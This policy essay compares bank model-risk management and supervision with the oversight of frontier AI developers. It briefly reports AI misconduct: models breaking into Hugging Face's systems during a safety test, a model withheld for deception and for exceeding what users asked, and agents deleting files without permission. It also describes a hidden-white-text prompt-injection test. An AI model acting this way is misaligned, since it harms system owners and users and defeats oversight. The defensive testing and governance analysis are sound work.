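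Banks set performance thresholds for their models and may adjust or rebuild a model that crosses one. A developer could decide in advance to suspend an agent feature after, for example, five confirmed cases in a week of the agent deleting files without permission. That would make it harder to explain the cases away while customers were waiting.

The bank in the earlier example used its scorecard only for credit lines of up to $5,000. Developers limit their models through refusals, account bans and restricted access to the most dangerous capabilities. But the bank's limit applies to its own employees, who have no reason to get around it, while a developer's limits have to work on strangers who may lie about what they want.

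The order of the work differs as well. A bank generally validates a model before using it, and validation is harmless because a bad scorecard on a validator's computer can't affect anyone's loan application. Testing a frontier model can itself cause harm. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. A developer therefore needs strong limits in place before validation starts, a step banks never needed.

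### Who can stop a release?

Frontier developers employ many of the leading experts on AI risk, so they have the expertise that effective challenge requires. Outsiders can't easily judge how independent these experts are or how much power they have. Two events at OpenAI, five days apart, provide conflicting evidence.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

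On October 3, David Robinson announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had quit OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and warned that the stakes of its failures were growing with the technology. He described his colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought that rushing from one launch to the next left them too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

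According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

Robinson knew the launch process better than almost any outside critic, but he had just resigned, and his essay gives only one side. His main complaint was about pace, while OpenAI's reply mostly concerns security and testing. The Astra decision answers his complaint better, because the company gave up a launch on safety grounds. Still, one cancelled launch can't show whether reviewers usually have enough time or influence. Testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release, which suggests that time is short.

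In the London Whale case, the office that wanted a new model hurried the people reviewing it. A frontier developer that wants outsiders to trust its reviewers would do better to follow SR 11-7's detailed advice on independence than the looser text that replaced it. The developer could decide in advance which test results would block a release, keep reviewers' bonuses separate from launch dates, and record each objection and the response to it. Someone could later use that record to find out whether the reviewers or the executives had stopped Astra.

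### Auditors who report to the board

Developers could also add an internal audit function, a team that checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board of directors instead of to the managers it checks. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should adopt this established practice before inventing new ones.

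Schuett relies on the Three Lines Model, a way of dividing responsibility for risk that is popular in finance. The first line provides the product and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line gives the first expert help, monitors it and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in the work of the other two.

At a frontier developer, the first line would be the teams that train and sell models, and the second would be the safety and security staff. Suppose the company's framework promises a security check before employees start using a new model. An auditor could choose 20 internal models and compare the date each check was completed with the date employees started using the model, without repeating any technical tests. If employees had started using six of the models too early, she would tell the board.

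Schuett expects internal auditors to find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture, and provide a contact point for whistleblowers. Robinson's criticism reached the public through a magazine, and a colleague with similar worries might prefer a private route to the board. Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice.

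Two years later, Gomez and colleagues found that developers hired outsiders to test particular capabilities and obtained security certificates, but there was still little evidence that anyone checked their governance or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice now requires its signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but it lets them decide who does the assessment.

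Gomez and colleagues compare three levels at which auditors could work:

| Level | Example of what auditors would check | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour | Quickly, as models and methods of attack change |
| Surrounding systems | Whether access controls, logs and incident response work | More slowly |
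| Governance | Who can delay a release, and how warnings reach the board | Slowest |

At the current pace of releases, a yearly audit of a model would often describe one the company had already replaced. A yearly audit of who can delay a release would stay useful for longer, and would cost less because it needs few AI specialists. The company would still need to check its models frequently, since good governance can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing.

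Outside auditors are more independent, but every outsider with access to a company's code and test results could leak them. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a chief audit executive inside the company could lead the work and bring in outside specialists, with different levels of access for different people. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as the board chooses the chief auditor and the chief executive can't dismiss her for an unwelcome report.

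### When the bank is the customer

A bank is responsible for how it uses a purchased language model, even though it can't inspect the model and the supplier may update it often. The opinion piece in American Banker points out that a contract with the supplier may protect the bank's data but doesn't control how employees use the tool.

For a narrow task, a bank can learn a lot about a model without seeing inside it. The bank that uses a language model to read incomes from applicants' statements could check 2,000 of the model's figures against ones staff worked out by hand. If 30 are wrong, the error rate is 1.5 percent, give or take about half a percentage point. The bank could also run a second company's model on the same statements and investigate any disagreements, which Hsu calls "champion-challenger". Or it could hide a line of white text in a test statement, telling the model to report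 an income of $9,000, and check whether the model reports that figure.

These tests work because the errors are common and the right answers are known. The bank can't use them to find out whether training left a rare flaw in the model. The developer is better placed to look for that kind of flaw.

Hsu considers whether banks and AI companies could divide their duties under a "shared responsibility" arrangement, as banks and cloud computing companies do. The developer might be responsible for protecting and testing the model and giving notice of changes, and the bank for its instructions, the systems it lets the model reach, and checking the results. Such a division would need careful drafting, because model risk managers from ten British banks and building societies complained at a roundtable in October 2025, held by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, that many AI suppliers came from outside banking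 and were unfamiliar with its compliance rules and controls.

Small banks depend most on suppliers but have the least power over them. Hsu suggests developing good arrangements for groups of similar banks, so that the largest banks' expensive procedures don't become the standard for everyone. If a hundred community banks shared one assessment of a popular model, they could afford better testers than any of them could alone, and the developer would have more reason to answer their questions.

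### Why did the regulators leave generative AI out?

The bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2. They may have done so because model risk management doesn't fit the technology, or only because they weren't ready.

Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. The agencies' stated reason is that the technology is new and changing quickly, which is a reason to wait. According to the OCC, the request for information they promised would cover both model risk management in general and banks' use of generative AI, so they evidently still see a connection between the two. The OCC also included model risk management in the framework it gave its examiners in November.

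But the method fits badly in places. SR 26-2 defines a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates", and a letter drafted by a chatbot is not an estimate of that kind. The writer in American Banker thinks the exclusion gives banks no excuse to relax, but also considers it nearly impossible to fully validate tools before use when they change after the bank adopts them.

Britain's definition of a model covers outputs in words, so its experience partly tests whether banks' method of managing models works for AI. The managers at the roundtable described gaps in how their banks classified, listed, monitored and validated AI. Complying with the British principles had required many more staff. The managers were still debating what counts as a model, and they recognised that a bank can have an incentive to classify a tool as something else to avoid the work. But they welcomed the principles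 and were using them to coordinate their response. The group was small, and Oliver Wyman sells advice on the subject, but the managers' account suggests that banks can use the method for AI if they pay for the extra staff.

Hsu is more worried about banks that assume AI fits their existing controls. Before the 2008 financial crisis, he recalls, investors and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low-risk, including debt built from much riskier mortgages. He fears that banks will make a similar "category error" by treating AI as merely a model, software or a supplier's service, because they already have separate controls for each. ChatGPT calculates outputs like a model, carries out tasks like software and, like a supplier's service, comes from another company. A bank that sends it only to the model validators could overlook what it might do with access to a trading account. Even a bank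 that uses all three sets of controls could miss a danger particular to AI, such as instructions hidden in a document.

Banks could adapt and combine these controls around each use of AI, or build a separate framework for it. Hsu doesn't yet think either approach is best for every bank. He also doubts the three lines are easy to apply. For example, if a bank uses an AI tool to rewrite its old software, it isn't clear who would be the first line and who would be the second.

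Others reply that the principles still hold. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation for managing model risk even as banks adopt AI. The American Banker writer says a bank still has to know the risk, where a model's output goes and who is accountable. These principles are right, but they are so general that they would hold after almost any change in technology. They don't specify how a validator should test an agent, which is where Hsu thinks the old procedures fail.

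Hsu's remedy is to focus on outcomes and trust process less. That is good advice for a bank that can count its chatbot's mistakes every week, but much less useful to a developer trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened, because there are no outcomes to study. Until the developer has a better way to estimate rare failures, it has to rely more on process, including the limits it sets before testing and the reviewers who can stop a release.

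## Should frontier developers be supervised as banks are?

OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. If the company had chosen to release the model, no US official would have had the legal power to read the test results and stop the release. Some researchers want to create that power by supervising frontier developers much as governments supervise banks.

### Two powers that need each other

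Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as the combination of two powers. Supervisors can gather non-public information by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff of any rank, without first opening an investigation. They can also choose how to respond, from offering informal advice to delaying a product. Officials need both powers because information alone doesn't let them change anything, and if they read only the company's summaries, they will often act on the wrong thing.

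Wills's main argument is that rules for AI go out of date quickly. If Congress had required developers in 2024 to test every chatbot before releasing it, the rule would not cover an agent that a developer's own staff use for months before any release. A supervisor could learn about the agent from the staff and ask for tests without waiting for a new law.

Under his proposal, a statute would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and ask for more information if something worried them. At first they might mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If supervisors found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also stagger releases so that safety-critical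 institutions have time to prepare for a new capability.

In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise an industry only if no other form of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. He concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions.

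Other proposals share parts of this design. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for safety standards, registration and reporting. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) would start with a broad duty, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and have regulators watch closely how developers meet it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses.

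### Officials assigned to one company

Some supporters also want supervision to be continuous, with a permanent team for each developer. A team that stays with one company learns whom to ask and notices when the answers change. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. These teams spent most of their time on reports that the banks sent daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. They also met managers regularly and sometimes examined one subject in depth.

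A team supervising an AI developer might receive weekly counts of how often agents exceeded their permissions, read the logs behind the worst cases, and ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision. It would occasionally try to reproduce a surprising safety test result.

Nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at US power plants, but British bank supervisors tend to work from their own offices. AI supervisors could probably do the same, since most of the evidence is electronic. They might still visit a developer to study a model's internal workings, so that no copy of the weights left the building.

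This kind of attention is expensive. In finance and nuclear power, supporters justify it on the grounds that accidents do great damage and there are few firms to supervise. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI. If five developers each had a team of 20, the supervisor would need 100 people. Assuming $600,000 per person for pay and overheads, an invented figure, that is $60 million a year, or $12 million per developer. This would be a noticeable expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, at 2.4 percent, but not for one with $20 billion.

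The comparison is weaker on measurement. Bank supervisors have capital ratios, and nuclear inspectors have estimates of how often a reactor core might be damaged, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a frontier model is. Supporters say this makes flexible judgement more necessary than fixed rules. The lack of a measure also makes it harder to tell whether the supervisor's judgement was good.

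### What gives bank supervisors their hold

Banks usually do what supervisors ask, even when the request isn't legally binding. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, shows that this compliance has always depended on supervisors' control over something the bank needs.

After 1863, the OCC granted national banks their charters and could close a bank that broke the conditions. Closing a bank deprived its customers of credit, so the OCC often asked for safer practices instead, keeping closure as a threat. The Federal Reserve later gained similar influence from its power to lend to banks that were short of cash, and the FDIC from its power to withdraw deposit insurance. Congress added milder penalties, including orders to stop unsafe practices (1966) and fines (1978). Supervisors can also delay a merger, and banks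 fix problems much faster while they wait for approval.

| What a bank needs | Nearest AI counterpart | What a US law would have to create |
|---|---|---|
| A licence to operate | New York's registration, which doesn't depend on safety | A ban on training or running frontier models without a licence |
| Deposit insurance | None | A benefit reserved for supervised developers, such as limited protection from lawsuits |
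| Emergency loans from the central bank | None; government contracts are the closest | A rule that agencies buy only from supervised developers |
| Approval for mergers | Voluntary federal review before release | A power to delay a release, with a deadline |

Fees protect the supervisor rather than put pressure on the bank. All three federal bank regulators fund themselves, so Congress can't cut their funding through its yearly budget. New York's AI office already charges developers for its costs, and a federal supervisor could do the same.

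Deposit insurance also helps to explain why banks are supervised. Insured depositors have little reason to care what a bank does with their money, so the government has to monitor the bank on their behalf. This part of the justification doesn't apply to AI developers, which have no such guarantee. The other part does apply, because a frontier model's failure, like a bank's, can hurt people who never dealt with it.

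A US supervisor of AI would therefore depend almost entirely on the licence, which the OCC's early history suggests is risky. If hospitals and banks rely on a developer's model, officials will rarely shut the developer down, and its managers will know it. The law would need to give officials fines and orders they could realistically use. The European Commission already has such powers.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's voluntary review of frontier models is in effect a licensing regime. If so, developers are already subject to officials' discretion, without the deadlines, written reasons and appeals that a statute could guarantee.

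### The quarrel over bank supervision

Nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing the way an environmental regulator can measure the smoke from a factory. As Tarullo explains, bank rules therefore use stand-ins for risk, such as the capital a bank must hold against each kind of loan, and banks adapt to them. Early international rules required no capital for credit lines of up to a year but some for longer ones, and soon a high percentage of credit lines lasted just under a year. The banks complied, but they were taking more risk than regulators had assumed.

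Tarullo thinks the supervisor's distinctive job is to catch banks that obey a rule while defeating its purpose. The thresholds in AI laws encourage the same behavior. A developer could stop training just below 10²⁶ operations and compensate by giving the model more time to reason when people use it. Only someone inside the company would be likely to know why it stopped there.

The current heads of the agencies have narrowed examiners' focus to material financial risks, as bankers wanted. The Federal Reserve also announced plans in October 2025 to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. Tarullo calls the narrower focus "badly misguided", because weak processes can undermine a bank's safety while its capital still looks adequate. But he accepts that examiners sometimes insist on one supposed best practice when a bank's own method works just as well.

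Tarullo also doubts that tougher leaders would be enough. Agency heads can't watch most of what examiners do, so they set priorities, which turn into a checklist. An examiner who completes the checklist has some protection if the bank later fails for another reason. One who pursues a concern that isn't on the list has less time for the items that are, and her superiors may rebuff her. Supervisors have told Tarullo that a bank's failure seems remote, while departing from their leaders' priorities would hurt their careers immediately. Examiners can therefore burden a bank with minor findings and still miss the problem that makes it fail.

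This is a bigger problem for Wills than the bankers' complaints, because his case for supervising AI relies on officials noticing dangers that nobody has listed. An agency supervising AI could reserve part of each team's time for unlisted problems and reward people who find them, but it would be tempted to take that time back when it got busy. Tarullo suspects the best long-term remedy in banking may be to give supervisors their own AI tools.

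### Who would the supervisors listen to?

The usual worry about supervision is capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Supervisors who work with one developer for years may adopt its managers' outlook or hope for jobs there. Tarullo is less convinced by the concern about jobs. He cites research suggesting that banks hire supervisors for their knowledge of the rules, and he thinks a bank would want the most rigorous ones.

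He worries more about politics. In normal times, almost nobody campaigns for banks to lend less. When regulators proposed guidance on commercial property loans in 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks later failed, many with large losses on such loans. AI supervisors would face similar pressure whenever they delayed a popular model, but they would also have organised support. In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government. ARI (2026), a member of the coalition, published the letter.

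Wills's remedies for capture include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a firm they supervised, and examining the same issue at several firms at once. The last would work well because there are so few frontier developers. But rotation loses the knowledge that a dedicated team is meant to build, and a long wait could keep a specialist out of much of her field.

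Elected officials can also capture a supervisor. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the law that stopped presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, but possibly not to the Federal Reserve. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposes a new agency, preferably with about five members, but thinks Congress probably can't make it independent. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss its members without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. Even a self-funded US supervisor might therefore go easy on a developer the president favoured, or delay a rival's release.

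### Expertise, discretion and secrets

Governments may not be able to hire people who understand the technology. Between 1999 and 2024, the assets of the five largest US bank holding companies more than tripled after inflation, by Tarullo's figures, while the number of OCC examiners rose by about 27 percent. The FDIC found that its team at Signature Bank, which failed in 2023, had been short of staff and suitable experience. Frontier developers pay far more than most bank jobs do. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are unsuited to detecting AI's dangers or judging developers' safeguards.

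Wills replies that an agency can offer public service and real decision-making power. That will attract some people, and government testers in Britain and the United States have already found flaws that developers missed. But an agency should still use its fees to pay more than ordinary civil service salaries, which it could afford because it needs so few people.

Discretion can also produce arbitrary decisions. Two teams might treat the same safety test differently, and a developer might not know what would satisfy either. This happens in banking, where state and federal examiners often rate the same bank differently. Written reasons, deadlines and appeals to someone outside the team would help, but they would also make supervision slower and more like a court.

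The agency's scope could grow as well. A supervisor created to prevent attacks on power grids might later receive complaints about privacy, jobs or political opinions in a chatbot's answers. Each might deserve attention, but together they could distract the staff from the most serious dangers, and handling complaints about political opinions would give officials influence over what models may output. Wills would confine the supervisor to the gravest risks and leave other matters to other regulators. Congress could write that limit into the statute but could also remove it later.

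Supervisors who hold a developer's secrets become a target for spies and thieves. If they inspect weights and safeguards only on the developer's premises, a thief who broke into the agency could steal its reports but not the models. The reports could still help an attacker, because they would describe weaknesses that the developer hadn't yet fixed. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

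### Delay and false confidence

Opponents of regulation think its greatest harm would be lost innovation. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the "permissionless innovation" that the libertarian writer Adam Thierer favours, in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) also prefers existing law, applied industry by industry, and asks who would set the criteria for judging a model safe enough. If developers release a major model about every 110 days, a 30-day delay would take up more than a quarter of the time between releases. The public would also wait longer for improvements in medicine or network security.

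Wills answers that supervision can begin with watching and advising, and become stricter only if officials find evidence of danger. *Radical Optionality* similarly recommends that governments acquire the power to gather information soon, without creating significant barriers to innovation. This answer works well for the power to gather information, which requires little from a developer beyond staff time and some risk of leaks. It is weaker for the power to delay, because overcautious officials could do real harm. The study of banks that received extra attention from the Federal Reserve found no loss of growth, but those supervisors weren't approving each new product.

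Finally, the public may assume that a supervised company is safe, but Silicon Valley Bank was supervised and still failed. Supervision is also confidential, so outsiders seldom learn that an examiner was too lenient until the bank fails, whereas a bank that thinks its examiner is too strict can complain to Congress. Congress has partly addressed this by requiring an inspector general to review any failure that costs the deposit insurance fund a material amount, currently more than $50 million. An AI law could require a published review after every serious incident. It should require reviews of near misses too, so that the public doesn't have to wait for a disaster to learn that the supervisor had been ignoring warnings.

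### Would something simpler work?

Wills's first condition is that no other approach would work. Four alternatives can be judged by what the overseer can see, how soon it can act, how independent it is, and who can hold it accountable.

| | Access | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Records, staff and meetings | Can act before release | Depends on funding and on who can dismiss its head | Weak while findings are secret; better after a published review |
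| Fixed rules | Only what the rule demands | Quick to apply, slow to rewrite | Fairly strong, as everyone faces the same text | Strong: the rules are public and courts can interpret them |
| Licensed private auditors | What the licence or contract secures | Can examine before release, but usually can't stop it | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Through the agency that licenses them |
| Liability and insurance | Courts can order records after harm; insurers can ask earlier | Mostly slow | Strong in court | Public judgments, unless the parties settle |
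| Disclosure alone | What the developer publishes | Quick | None | Mainly public criticism |

Fixed rules work where people already know what good practice looks like. A duty to protect weights from theft, or to report a break-in within 72 hours, doesn't need an official's judgement in each case. Rules are less useful for deciding whether a new kind of agent is safe.

Private auditing is the most serious alternative to supervision. Under *The Frontier Act*, a bill published by Rep. Trahan's office, licensed organisations would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance and risk controls are adequate. This goes further than the Illinois law, under which an auditor checks compliance. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses "regulatory markets", in which government-licensed private regulators compete for developers' business. Competition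 could produce better tests, and private regulators could pay market salaries. But developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would still need experts who could recognise lenient regulators and revoke their licences.

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a single private body of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices US securities brokers and is supervised by a federal agency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the new body's effectiveness would depend on design choices officials were then making. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on the lessons of financial crises, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but thinks they can't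 replace public oversight. An AI version would have only a handful of frontier developers to fund and advise it, so it would find it harder than FINRA does to stay independent of any one member.

Liability gives developers a reason to be careful and leaves them to choose the precautions. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can't pay for $200 billion of damage, and insurers have no record of past disasters to base premiums on. Victims may also struggle to prove negligence. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* expects developers to argue that they couldn't have foreseen a harm because an AI agent caused it in a novel way, and urges courts to reject that argument. Even if courts do reject it, they will hear the case only after the harm has occurred.

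Disclosure is the cheapest option, but it depends heavily on definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that officials could defeat the purpose of the EU's reporting duty by relying only on the wording of one definition of a serious incident. As with system cards, outsiders also can't check what the developer left out.

None of the alternatives provides as much access before harm occurs as supervision does, which supports Wills's argument. Several offer more accountability, and private auditors might offer more expertise. A government could combine these approaches, using fixed rules for settled matters, auditors for technical tests, and a small public team entitled to see everything the auditors see.

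### What the banks want

Banks have an interest in this argument because supervisors hold them responsible for AI that they buy from companies that have no supervisor. In a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, two trade groups asked regulators to apply "comparable standards to comparable risks" across bank and non-bank providers (Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers, 2026). The groups added that if regulators consider intervention an effective way to manage AI's wider risks, it should cover critical infrastructure generally and not only banks.

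They also explained that a bank unhappy with its AI supplier may be unable to switch without damaging its own services. They want standard disclosures from AI suppliers and want US regulators to use the Bank Service Company Act, which lets officials examine some of the outside companies that serve banks. The banks would gain from passing some of their burden to developers, and the same letter asks for lighter demands on banks. Even so, direct examination could save effort, because regulators would probably learn more from one thorough examination of a widely used model than a thousand banks could learn by each sending the developer a questionnaire.

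Europe may be the first to supervise frontier developers like banks. *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that officials discussing the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act in Paris in December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct financial supervision. Because the act is about keeping financial firms' technology running, its supervisors could ask whether a developer's outage would stop payments, but they would have little reason to ask whether the developer's model could help someone make a weapon.

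### Facts that would change minds

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, but much of it is about facts that governments could investigate before passing a full licensing law.

Supporters believe that officials with access to a company would find dangers that its staff and auditors miss or keep quiet about. To test this, a few developers could let a third party hide known flaws in their safeguards and records, then have a public team and a private auditor examine the same systems separately. If the public team found no more than the auditor, the case for supervision would be much weaker. Some of the flaws should be on neither team's checklist, because Tarullo expects supervisors to miss those.

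The two sides also disagree about how much developers already disclose. Officials could check a random sample of a developer's internal incident logs and count how many serious events the developer reported to a regulator. If it reported nearly all of them, disclosure and a few fixed rules might be enough for now.

An agency could test whether longer service leads to capture by replacing some teams' members after two years and others' after five. An outside panel could then grade the teams' findings without knowing which team wrote them. If the longer-serving teams found more problems and were no more lenient, the case for permanent teams would be stronger.

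To measure how much supervision slows innovation, the agency could record how many days each of its requests delayed a release and what it found as a result. A supervisor that delayed ten models by a month each and found nothing would have a hard time defending its powers. If one of those delays exposed a failed safeguard, it would be debatable whether the fix justified the combined ten months of delay.
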